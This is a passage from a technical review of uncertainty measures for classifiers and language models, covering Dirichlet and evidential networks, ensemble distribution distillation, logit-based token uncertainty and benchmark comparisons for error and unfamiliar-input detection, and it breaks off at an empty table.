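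These tests also provide little evidence about the 100-class problem that motivates the method, because they use only ten classes. The paper's only experiment with about 100 classes classifies actions in videos from UCF-101, which has 101 categories. It uses a λ of 0.8, which gives a prior weight of 80.8, so 100 units of evidence for one action would still produce a probability of only 0.56. Re-EDL improved the AUROC for detecting unknown actions from 77.1% to 78.0% on one test set and from 81.5% to 82.4% on another, but a light prior can't explain these gains.

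Evidential methods perform badly with 1,000 classes. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet in *probly*, using the same type of base network. Evidential and posterior networks were both worse than an ordinary single network at abstaining on likely errors, and were among the worst at detecting images very unlike the training data. A heavy prior may be part of the reason, but the benchmark did not vary the prior weight, and Dirichlet networks are hard to train at this scale for other reasons too.

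### A prior weight that changes with the evidence

Jøsang and colleagues wanted a prior that is flat when there is no evidence and light as soon as some arrives. If E is the total evidence, their prior weight is

W = (K + C K E)/(1 + K E),

where C is a constant, typically 2. With no evidence, W equals K. With 1,000 classes, a single observation reduces it from 1,000 to 3.0, and it then approaches 2. Liu and colleagues adopt this formula in their own evidential method.

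The formula improves the predictions but disrupts mutual information. With 1,000 classes and C = 2, mutual information rises from 0.42 with no evidence to 3.91 after one observation, because the other 999 parameters fall from 1 to 0.003. It drops back below its starting value only after 26 observations of the same class. With ten classes, the first observation also raises mutual information, from 0.37 to 0.71. An input with no evidence can therefore look more certain than one with a little. Vacuity, defined as W/α0, falls from 1 to 0.75 after the first observation with 1,000 classes, so it is the safer score for a network of this kind. The close match that Liu and colleagues found between the two scores can hold only where evidence is plentiful.

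Nemenman and colleagues made the prior less informative in a different way, by averaging over many values of β, weighted so that every expected entropy between 0 and ln K is equally likely. In their tests with 1,000 categories, this reduced the error in the estimated entropy to about 10% with as few as 30 samples. For a classifier with no evidence, the average entropy and the mutual information under this prior would both be half of their maximum, ln K, for any number of classes K. With 1,000 classes, each would be 3.45.

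However, the prior is a mixture of Dirichlets, so the exact formulas for a single Dirichlet no longer apply to the whole. Nemenman also warns that the method fails when one category has probability 0.5 and a huge number of others share the rest equally. A classifier that only partly recognises an object could easily produce such a prediction.

### How unlikely classes dominate

With many classes, differential entropy depends mainly on classes that the model considers very unlikely. The large-parameter approximation contains the term ½ Σ ln m_c, so halving the mean probability m_c of any class lowers the entropy by 0.35, whether the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.0002 to 0.0001. With 1,000 classes, there are usually hundreds with very small mean probabilities and only a few with large ones.

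Consider two Dirichlets on 1,000 classes, both with a precision of one million and a mean of 0.9 for the first class.

- In the first, the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.1 equally, with parameters of about 100 each.
- In the second, 500 of those classes have parameters of 10, and the other 499 have parameters of about 190.

The second Dirichlet's differential entropy is 430 nats lower than the first's, although both have the same likely class and the same amount of evidence. Lowering the first Dirichlet's entropy by that much without changing its mean would take about 2.4 times as much evidence. Differential entropy could therefore rank two photographs of the same dog very differently because of how the network distributes tiny probabilities among furniture classes.

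Mutual information barely changes, from 0.000499 to 0.000495, even though the 999 unlikely classes account for almost all of it in both examples. *Not Just How Much, But Where* gives the contribution of class c as Var(μ_c)/(2m_c), which equals (1 − m_c)/[2(α0 + 1)] for a Dirichlet. A class with a mean near zero therefore contributes ten times as much as the class with a mean of 0.9. Because the unlikely classes each contribute nearly the same amount, moving probability among them has little effect.

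Ensembles behave differently because they have no prior spread over the classes. Two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a mutual information of 0.368, and adding 998 classes to which both give zero probability does not change it. The mutual information of an ensemble with M members cannot exceed ln M, and this limit often matters more than the number of classes. Applying a threshold from an ensemble to a Dirichlet network is therefore risky, even on the same task.

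### Making values comparable

Dividing mutual information by its maximum, ln K, puts every value between 0 and 1, but the value for the flat Dirichlet still falls from 0.28 with two classes to 0.06 with 1,000. A threshold of 0.1 would flag an output with no evidence in a ten-class task but miss one in a 100-class task.

One could instead divide mutual information by its value for the flat Dirichlet, ln K − H_K + 1, so that a prediction with no evidence always scores 1. This works only for networks with W = K, and it makes the maximum score rise from 3.6 with two classes to 16.4 with 1,000. No divisor that depends only on K can work in every case, because mutual information can stay constant, grow as ln K or grow as K − 1.

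Replacing differential entropy with the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet gives the flat Dirichlet a value of zero for every K, but the values for other Dirichlets still depend on K. Dividing by K − 1, the dimension of the simplex, helps in some cases. The table compares the adjustments on the flat Dirichlet, a Dirichlet with every parameter equal to 34, and the posterior from a flat prior after 99 observations of one class.

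| K | Flat: mutual information / ln K | Flat: differential entropy / (K − 1) | All parameters 34: KL / (K − 1) | 99 observations of one class: KL | 99 observations of one class: KL / (K − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | −0.35 | 1.38 | 6.56 | 3.28 |
| 10 | 0.16 | −1.42 | 1.36 | 20.4 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 0.09 | −3.63 | 1.35 | 66.0 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | −5.91 | 1.35 | 91.7 | 0.09 |

Dividing differential entropy by K − 1 does not make it comparable across different numbers of classes, because the value for a flat distribution still changes by roughly ln K. The KL divergence per dimension is almost constant when every class has the same evidence, so it suits comparisons of evidence per class. It is misleading when the total evidence is fixed. With the 99 observations, the KL divergence rises with K, but its value per dimension falls. The mean probability of the observed class also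 falls, from 98% with three classes to 9% with 1,000.

To compare amounts of evidence, it is simpler to report α0 − W. This is zero when there is no evidence, for any number of classes and any prior weight, and it is 99 in every row of the last example. Computing it requires W, which is known for an evidential network but not for a prior network or a distilled ensemble, because their parameters have no separate prior part.

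None of these adjustments is necessary for deciding which inputs to flag. One can set the threshold at a quantile of the chosen score on familiar data held out from training. For example, the 95th percentile flags about 5% of familiar inputs, whatever the number of classes, the prior weight or the units. Dividing every score by ln K first flags the same inputs, because dividing by a positive constant does not change the order of the scores. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the true rate of false alarms has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

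The quantile threshold needs recalculating whenever the list of classes, the prior weight or the size of the ensemble changes. It controls only the share of familiar inputs that the system flags. If the score ranks inputs badly, as differential entropy may when unlikely classes dominate it, the threshold will produce the expected number of false alarms but still miss most of the unfamiliar inputs.

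## Fitting a Dirichlet over thousands of classes

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten passes for every input, and its predictions have no differential entropy. Ensemble distribution distillation deals with both problems by fitting a single Dirichlet network, the student, to the members' predictions. One pass through the student then gives differential entropy and mutual information. Ordinary distillation trains the student to match only the ensemble's average prediction, which discards the disagreement among the members.

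Ryabinin and colleagues could not get the original maximum-likelihood training to begin converging on tasks with 1,000 and 40,000 classes, and they traced the failure to the gradients of the loss.

### Why maximum likelihood concentrates on improbable classes

Maximum likelihood treats each member's prediction as a draw from the student's Dirichlet. Let L_c be the members' average of ln μ_c. The loss for one input is minus the average log density:

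loss = Σ ln Γ(α_c) − ln Γ(α0) − Σ (α_c − 1) L_c.

Each α_c is the exponential of a raw score, and the gradient with respect to that score is

α_c [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α0) − L_c].

The difference ψ(α_c) − ψ(α0) is the average log probability of class c under the student's Dirichlet, so training pushes the student to match the ensemble's log probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, α_c/α0 − m_c, compares the probabilities themselves. On a log scale, an error in a tiny probability can outweigh an error in a large one. Predicting 0.001 when the target is 0.0000001 gives an error of 9.2, while predicting 0.5 when the target is 1 gives an error of only 0.69.

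Suppose there are 1,000 classes and the untrained student outputs the flat Dirichlet. All the ensemble members give the first class a probability of 0.9999 and divide the remaining 0.0001 equally among the other 999.

1. For every class, ψ(1) − ψ(1000) is −7.48.
2. For the first class, L_c is almost zero, so the gradient is −7.48.
3. For each of the others, L_c is ln(0.0001/999), or −16.12, so the gradient is −7.48 + 16.12 = 8.63.

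Each of the 999 improbable classes therefore has a larger gradient than the correct class. With cross-entropy, the gradients are −0.999 for the correct class and 0.001 for each of the others.

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of classes. Each entry is the combined size of the improbable classes' gradients divided by the size of the likely class's gradient. The last column applies the remedy described later, a target Dirichlet with the same mean and a precision of 100K.

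| Classes K | Cross-entropy | Maximum likelihood | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,150 | 0.61 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 30,900 | 0.61 |

The imbalance shrinks during training but does not disappear. If the student has 1,000 classes, a precision of 90,000 and a mean of 0.9995 for the first class, its prediction is already nearly right. The gradient is then −36 for the first class and −0.81 for each of the others, so the gradients for the other classes still add up to 22 times the gradient for the first.

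Ryabinin and colleagues point to two more weaknesses of maximum likelihood. An ensemble gives only a few predictions per input, which makes the loss noisy, and those predictions may not follow a Dirichlet distribution.

### The proxy Dirichlet and reverse KL

Their remedy first turns the ensemble's predictions into a target Dirichlet, the proxy, and then trains the student to match it:

1. Average the members' predictions to get the mean, m.
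2. Compute the reverse mutual information, R = Σ m_c (ln m_c − L_c).
3. Estimate the precision as (K − 1)/(2R). This inverts the large-parameter approximation, in which disagreement is about (K − 1)/(2α0).
4. Multiply each m_c by this precision and add 1, which gives the proxy's parameters β_c.
5. Minimise the reverse divergence, KL(student ‖ proxy), adding 1 to the student's parameters as well.

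For two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), R is 0.511 and the estimated precision is 0.98. The proxy's parameters are (1.49, 1.49), and its mutual information is 0.141, compared with 0.368 for the ensemble. Most of the drop comes from adding 1 to each parameter; without that step, the value would be 0.311. The proxy is meant only to rank inputs in the same order as the ensemble, so a threshold set on the ensemble's scores will not carry over.

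Adding 1 to every parameter also flattens the mean when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes and an estimated precision of 9,000, a mean probability of 0.9 falls to 0.81. Subtracting the 1 before computing the prediction avoids this.

Ryabinin and colleagues add the 1 because the digamma function and its slope change very steeply for parameters below 1, which makes training unstable.

The choice of reverse KL matters because the forward divergence again compares log probabilities, so it has the same problem as maximum likelihood. Leaving out the added 1s, the gradient of the reverse divergence is

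α_c [(α_c − β_c) ψ′(α_c) − (α0 − β0) ψ′(α0)],

where β0 is the proxy's precision. This compares the parameters directly. A likely class has a target parameter in the tens of thousands, so it dominates the gradient. Prior networks use the same divergence for a different reason, to avoid sparse outputs where classes overlap.

### The ImageNet and translation experiments

In 2021, Ryabinin and colleagues showed that distribution distillation could work at this scale by training ten ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and distilling them into one network.

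| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 75.9% | 4.8% |
| Ensemble of ten | 79.0% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary distillation | 77.0% | 1.6% |
| Distribution distillation | 77.1% | 1.6% |

They then tested how well each uncertainty score separated ordinary test images from four unusual sets. They measured disagreement with reverse mutual information and did not report differential entropy. The entries are AUROCs in percent.

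| Unusual images | Ensemble, total uncertainty | Ensemble, reverse MI | Proxy, reverse MI | Student, total uncertainty | Student, reverse MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects (ImageNet-O) | 54.6 | 62.7 | 62.9 | 52.0 | 53.2 |
| Misleading photographs (ImageNet-A) | 88.8 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 86.8 | 84.6 |
| Corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | 82.0 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 80.1 | 76.9 |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 86.1 | 84.1 | 84.0 | 83.7 | 81.4 |

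Disagreement was the better score only for the unfamiliar objects, and the student lost most of the ensemble's ability to detect them. The loss occurred when the student learned to predict the proxy from the image, not because of the Dirichlet shape, since the proxy kept all of that ability. On the other three sets, an ordinary distilled network's total uncertainty did slightly better than either of the student's scores.

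The translation experiment gives stronger support for measuring disagreement. The researchers distilled an ensemble of ten English-to-German models trained on the WMT17 dataset, with 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the classes. A single model scored 28.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The ensemble scored 30.1, ordinary distillation 29.4 and distribution distillation 29.5. The next table gives AUROCs for detecting unusual input sentences.

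| Unusual input | Ensemble, total uncertainty | Ensemble, reverse MI | Student, total uncertainty | Student, reverse MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with shuffled tokens | 83.7 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 97.1 |
| Speech transcripts | 67.8 | 73.7 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| German | 39.5 | 82.4 | 38.3 | 70.9 |
| French | 25.0 | 73.6 | 15.9 | 60.1 |

Total uncertainty did worse than chance at detecting German and French sentences, because the models were more confident about these wrong-language sentences than about English ones. Reverse mutual information still detected many of them. But it didn't help find bad translations, where the student's two scores did about as well as a single model's total uncertainty.

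A more recent comparison is less favourable to the Dirichlet. In *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) treat the ensemble members' raw scores as draws from a Gaussian process and train a smaller student to output the process's mean and covariance. They attribute the weaker results of Dirichlet distillation partly to instability in learning the parameters.

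| Task | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original ensemble | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Proxy Dirichlet | 90.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 93.4% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original ensemble | 81.4% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Proxy Dirichlet | 67.6% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 79.7% | 9.5% |

The proxy Dirichlet had a lower calibration error than Park and colleagues' method on both tasks, although they write that their method consistently outperforms the others. But the proxy Dirichlet lost 14 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is hard to accept. These image tests had at most 100 classes and did not include detecting unfamiliar inputs, so they do not show which method better preserves disagreement. With the Gaussian method, one can estimate mutual information by sampling predictions, but the exact Dirichlet formulas do not apply.

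### Treating a language model's scores as evidence

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and it makes a new prediction for every token it writes. A low probability doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model to name a president. Its most likely first token had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would have been correct.

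Their method, LogTokU, tries to recover the amount of evidence from the raw scores, or logits, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. It takes the K tokens with the largest logits and uses the logits themselves as Dirichlet parameters. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy under this Dirichlet, and epistemic uncertainty is K/Σ(α_c + 1), a variant of vacuity. Multiplying the two gives the token's unreliability. *INSIGHT* (2025) applies the method to models that control robots. (It also refers to "differential entropy over the vocabulary", but a vocabulary is discrete, so the quantity is Shannon entropy.)

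Two candidate tokens with logits of 20 and 18 have softmax probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two with logits of 30 and 28. LogTokU distinguishes the two cases, with epistemic scores of 0.050 and 0.033. But a Dirichlet with parameters (20, 18) has a mean of (0.53, 0.47), not the model's (0.88, 0.12). Distributions drawn from it have an average entropy of 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69, while the model's prediction has an entropy of 0.37. Using the exponentials of the logits as parameters would preserve the prediction, but the precision would be about 551 million and the epistemic uncertainty would be almost zero.

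The overall level of the logits is also a doubtful measure of evidence, because cross-entropy does not determine it, just as it does not determine a Dirichlet network's precision. Ma and colleagues rewrite the loss as an evidential loss plus a term that restrains the logits, but when all the logits shift by the same amount, the changes in the two parts cancel. Weight decay and shared weights can still affect the level, so it may be a useful signal, but it is not a count of relevant training examples.

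Wang (2026) proves a more general result in *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction*. If a loss scores each prediction without reference to how often the context occurred, and the network can fit each context independently, the ideal output depends only on the proportions of the tokens that followed. On small character-level models of two novels, the precision from standard evidential training had almost no correlation with context counts once confidence was taken into account. Training the precision directly on context counts raised the correlation to 0.17 on *Moby-Dick*, for contexts whose counts Wang had withheld from training.

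LogTokU detected wrong answers better than several alternatives on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers. How much better depended on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Model | Test of correctness | LogTokU | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | Similarity to a reference answer | 79.8 | 72.5 | 53.7 |
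| LLaMA2-13B | Another language model's judgement | 61.9 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
| LLaMA3-70B | Similarity to a reference answer | 69.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 |
| LLaMA3-70B | Another language model's judgement | 61.0 | 55.3 | 56.8 |

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, extend the method to models whose logits are unavailable. They train a small model to imitate the large model's answers, then run each answer through the small model and use its logits. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, this method had an AUROC of 80.8%. The small model reached 77.8% before this training, so most of the signal did not come from imitating GPT-4.

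### How the number of tokens changes the score

Ma and colleagues keep only the top K tokens because most of the vocabulary has very low logits, which they regard as noise. Truncation also reduces the weight of the prior. Wang proves a bound for Dirichlet parameters of at least 1, under which a probability of 0.99 requires a precision of about 4 million with 40,000 tokens, but only 900 with ten.

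The choice of K changes what the score measures. LogTokU's epistemic score equals 1/(1 + the average of the top K logits), so including more tokens lowers the average and raises the score. It can also reverse the order of two predictions:

| Logits | Epistemic score, K = 2 | Epistemic score, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 18, then eight of 4 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 16, 16, then eight of 14 | 0.059 | 0.065 |

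With two tokens, the second prediction looks more uncertain. With ten, the first does, because its other candidates have low logits.

Ma and colleagues also use K for a second setting in LogTokU, the number of least reliable tokens it averages over in each answer. For LLaMA2-13B, averaging over 25 tokens gave an AUROC of 79.8%, while averaging over all tokens gave 69.1%, only slightly above the 68.8% for token entropy.

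In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026), K also determines how much the token score affects the choice of document. The system answers questions from several documents that may contradict each other. At each token, it favours the document with the highest sum of two scores: the model's probability that the document contains the answer, and the token score, which is 1 minus the average entropy of a Dirichlet over the top K tokens. The probability lies between 0 and 1, but the token score can fall to nearly 1 − ln K, or −1.30 for ten tokens.

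The token score also changes little when a prediction is confident. Each parameter is roughly the logit plus 1. If one token has a logit of 20 and nine others have logits of 10, the softmax gives the first a probability of 0.9996. The average entropy is still 2.24, close to the 2.28 for ten tokens with equal logits of 20.

This may help explain why the token score contributed little. With five documents per question and a small model, the full system answered 16.7% of the questions correctly on the researchers' benchmark of conflicting documents. Accuracy was 16.9% without the token score and 10.4% without the document score. It was 11.4% when the model was simply given all the documents.

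### Groups of answers and disagreement between models

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings instead of tokens. The usual procedure is to sample ten answers to the same question, use another model to group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. Suppose five answers are "Paris", three are "It is Paris" and two are "Lyon". The entropy is 1.03 if each wording is a separate class and 0.50 if the answers are grouped by meaning. With ten samples, the entropy can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30, however large the vocabulary.

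Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty, not mutual information, when all the samples come from one model. It can't distinguish a question with several good answers from one the model has no information about, and it is zero if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Its performance also varies by task. In tests by Cui and colleagues with LLaMA2-70B, its AUROC was 53.9% on TruthfulQA and 65.8% on TriviaQA, where it slightly outperformed their own method.

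Computing mutual information requires at least two predictive distributions for the same next token. They can come from several models, as in the translation experiment, or from one model given different information. Li and colleagues describe an earlier method, AdaCAD, that computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's next-token predictions with and without a retrieved document. This divergence is the mutual information of a two-member ensemble, so it cannot exceed ln 2.

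Keeping the top few tokens and combining the rest into a single "other" class saves computation. Merging classes can lower mutual information but never raise it, so the result is a lower bound on the value for the whole vocabulary. Discarding the remaining tokens and rescaling the top few to sum to one does not guarantee a lower bound. If two models assign the same proportions among the top tokens but different total probability to the rest, rescaling removes that difference.

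## Choosing a measure for the task: finding errors, unfamiliar inputs and examples to label

An uncertainty score that suits one task can be a poor choice for another. A score for finding errors should rank predictions by their chance of being wrong, whatever the cause. A score for finding unfamiliar inputs should ignore ambiguity in familiar ones. A score for choosing examples to label should favour those whose labels would change the model most.

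### Finding wrong predictions

If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the chance that its prediction is wrong is one minus the probability of the top class, so no other score can better rank predictions by their risk of error. Total uncertainty, the entropy of these probabilities, usually gives a similar ranking, but it also depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability. For example, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5, 0) is wrong half the time and has an entropy of 0.693, while (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is wrong only 40% of the time but has a higher entropy of 0.950.

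Mutual information and differential entropy also depend on the amount of evidence, which doesn't determine the chance of error. The table assumes that the mean of each Dirichlet gives the true class probabilities.

| Parameters | Chance of error | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1, 1) | 2% | 0.0083 | −7.25 |
| (14, 1, 1) | 12.5% | 0.053 | −3.55 |
| (34, 34, 34) | 67% | 0.0097 | −3.45 |
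| (1, 1, 1) | 67% | 0.265 | −0.69 |

Mutual information is five times higher for (14, 1, 1) than for (34, 34, 34), although the first prediction is much less likely to be wrong. The two predictions have nearly the same differential entropy.

Malinin and Gales compared the scores on trained networks. The next table gives the AUPR for detecting errors, in percent. Chance level is the error rate in the last column.

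| Data | Network | Top-class probability | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Differential entropy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dropout | 33.0 | 29.0 | 27.8 | – | 0.4 |
| MNIST | Prior network | 43.6 | 39.7 | 30.7 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 48.4 | 45.5 | 37.6 | – | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Prior network | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 45.5 | 8.5 |

The top-class probability had the highest AUPR in every row. The MNIST results are less reliable because each network made fewer than 100 errors. Differences in AUROC were smaller. For the prior network on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 92.2% with the top-class probability and 90.9% with differential entropy. Total uncertainty sometimes had a higher AUROC than the top-class probability. For a standard network trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the values were 91.8% and 90.1%.

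The advantage of the top-class probability is also less consistent on ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues let classifiers abstain on their least certain predictions and averaged the error rate on the rest over all abstention rates. Ranking by total uncertainty gave a lower average error than ranking by the top-class probability for five of eight methods, including deep ensembles (6.55% against 6.76%) and dropout (7.95% against 8.50%). But for ensembles that varied only the last layer, ranking by the top-class probability gave a much lower error (7.52% against 9.80%). On CIFAR-10, the average errors from the two scores never differed by more than 0.11 percentage points. The theoretical argument for the top-class probability depends on accurate probabilities, which may be harder to achieve with 1,000 classes, so both scores are worth comparing on validation data.

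Improving the classifier can help as much as changing the score. In the same ImageNet benchmark, accuracy on the predictions left after abstention, averaged over abstention rates, was 92.7% for a single network and 93.5% for an ensemble of ten. The single network took about three hours to train and the ensemble 25. Dropout (92.1%) and an evidential network (90.7%) did worse than the single network.

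An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, NeurIPS 2024), also found little room for improvement over a single network. The researchers reimplemented nineteen methods and tested eighteen on ImageNet, where most had an AUROC for detecting errors within 1.4 points of an ordinary network's. Evidential and posterior networks did considerably better, but they were less accurate classifiers, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy. A classifier whose mistakes are easy to detect can still give worse answers than its competitors after abstaining.

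Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki propose using the total variance of a Dirichlet fitted to an ensemble to decide when to abstain. They report results competitive with or better than those of evidential networks, but that comparison doesn't show that variance is a better score than the top-class probability. The total variance is (1 − Σ m_c²)/(α0 + 1), which is 0.167 for the flat example and 0.0065 for the ambiguous one. Both predictions are wrong two times in three, but a system using this score would abstain on the flat one first.

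### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends partly on how ambiguous the familiar data are. In Malinin and Gales's three-Gaussian experiment, differential entropy had an advantage over total uncertainty only when the classes overlapped.

Most CIFAR-10 photographs clearly show one object, so they resemble the separate classes. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for detecting unfamiliar images with networks trained on CIFAR-10.

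| Unfamiliar images | Network | Top-class probability | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Standard | 90.1 | 90.8 | – | – |
| SVHN | Dropout | 89.6 | 90.6 | 83.7 | – |
| SVHN | Prior network | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 87.5 | 88.7 | – | – |
| TinyImageNet | Dropout | 87.6 | 89.2 | 86.9 | – |
| TinyImageNet | Prior network | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

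The prior network's four scores differ by less than half a point on each set, but they differed greatly in the noisy-digit test. Its advantage over the other networks can't come from the choice of score, because even its top-class probability did better than any of their scores. Unlike the other networks, it had trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which were images from CIFAR-100.

When Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, dropout's mutual information did worse than its total uncertainty on all four unfamiliar sets. When they used SVHN, it did better on all four, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. A result on one familiar dataset is therefore weak evidence about which score will do better on another.

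Differential entropy had its clearest advantage on clean images when the unfamiliar inputs closely resembled the familiar ones. Semeion, like MNIST, is a set of handwritten digits, but its digits fill the whole image instead of having a blank border. A prior network trained on MNIST detected Semeion digits with an AUPR of 98.6% using differential entropy, 97.5% using total uncertainty and 90.8% using mutual information, compared with about 10% by chance.

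Deep ensembles don't consistently favour mutual information either. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, compared five-network ensembles with single networks, averaging over 25 runs. These are the AUROCs in percent:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Single network, entropy | Ensemble, total uncertainty | Ensemble, mutual information | Single network, feature density |
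|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4 | 97.7 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.4 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 81.5 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 83.1 |

Mutual information beat total uncertainty in only one of the five comparisons. Feature density, which needs only one network, matched or beat mutual information in all of them.

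Mukhoti and colleagues compute feature density by fitting a Gaussian for each class to the network's internal features after training. They treat an input as unfamiliar if the combined density at its features is low. This fails if the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. To prevent that, they use a network with residual connections and constrain its weights during training, so that distances between features roughly reflect distances between inputs. They measure ambiguity separately, using the entropy of the network's ordinary prediction.

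In a small example with both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, an ensemble's mutual information distinguished the two as intended. It was high only for the unfamiliar inputs, while the ensemble's total uncertainty was high for both kinds. The entropy of a single network was reliably high for the ambiguous inputs, but for the unfamiliar ones it could be high or low, depending on the training run. The usual image benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so this advantage has little effect on benchmark scores.

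### Larger and more recent comparisons

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether the scores could detect ImageNet photographs with moderate corruptions, such as added noise or blur. For methods that produce a second-order distribution, the best score was often not based on disagreement. A shallow ensemble, in which several outputs share most of one network, was the best of these methods when each used its best score, but it performed only as well as an ordinary network when the scores came from the entropy decomposition.

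One reason may be that the two parts of total uncertainty rise and fall together. Across the twelve methods with a second-order distribution, the average entropy and the mutual information had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer training examples in regions where images are ambiguous. Using a related decomposition, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

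The feature-density method of Mukhoti and colleagues came last in this test, with an AUROC of 67.5%. The best method also used distances between features, but Mucsányi and colleagues had trained it to detect corruptions of exactly the severity in the test, which gave it an advantage that disappeared at the next level of severity. Rankings on CIFAR-10 were also a poor guide to rankings on ImageNet, with a correlation below 0.5 on nine of thirteen tasks.

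In 2026, Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods on unfamiliar objects instead of corrupted images. Their "near" sets contain objects that resemble the ImageNet classes, while the "far" sets contain textures and photographs of plants and animals. The table gives average AUROCs, in percent, for some of the methods.

| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 78.8 | 80.3 |
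| Feature density | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Same ensemble, credal set | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Evidential network, vacuity | 73.5 | 74.3 |

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw scores by one constant, fitted on held-out data. It gave better results than mutual information from 100 dropout passes, and slightly better results than a ten-network ensemble on the near sets. Feature density worked reasonably well on the far sets but poorly on the near ones.

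The credal score used the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. A credal set contains every class-probability vector whose entries lie between the lowest and highest probabilities that the members give each class. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in this set. For two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the score is 0.368, the same as the mutual information. Adding eight members that predict (0.5, 0.5) lowers the mutual information to 0.074 but leaves the credal score unchanged, because the score depends only on the lowest and highest probabilities for each class. The credal score can therefore stay high when only a few members disagree, which may help to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it is also sensitive to one badly trained member.

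Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, ran a similar comparison on 14 benchmarks with six kinds of model and ten runs per configuration. They computed mutual information, two other measures of spread and three credal measures from the same predictions. Neither credal sets nor equally weighted predictions did better in every case, and the results depended heavily on which measure was used with each. The differences were clearer in detecting unfamiliar inputs than in abstaining on likely errors.

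Mutual information remains a strong choice among measures of disagreement. Hofman and colleagues compared it with a score based on variance and one based on the members' top classes, and it gave the highest AUROC for almost every method and dataset. With a deep ensemble trained on ImageNet, it reached 84.9% on one of the near sets, compared with 78.7% for variance and 78.0% for the top-class score. The top-class score is zero whenever all members choose the same class, however much their probabilities differ.

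Distances between features can still beat an ensemble on smaller tasks. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, and random noise. The distance to the nearest training examples had an average AUROC of 89.7%, compared with 88.3% for a five-network ensemble scored by variance. Ray's own method reached 94.8%, but Ray calibrated it on 5,000 other SVHN images, which may explain part of its lead.

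These 2026 comparisons provide little new evidence about differential entropy. Hofman and colleagues scored evidential and posterior networks by vacuity, and Wang and colleagues excluded Dirichlet models because there is no principled way to construct them from the other models' predictions. The evidence for differential entropy still comes mainly from prior networks trained with examples of unfamiliar inputs. The comparisons also don't show how any of the scores perform under deliberate attack.

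### Choosing examples to label

Mutual information has a stronger theoretical justification for choosing examples to label, because it measures how much information about the model a label is expected to provide.

| Input | Group A predicts | Group B predicts | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
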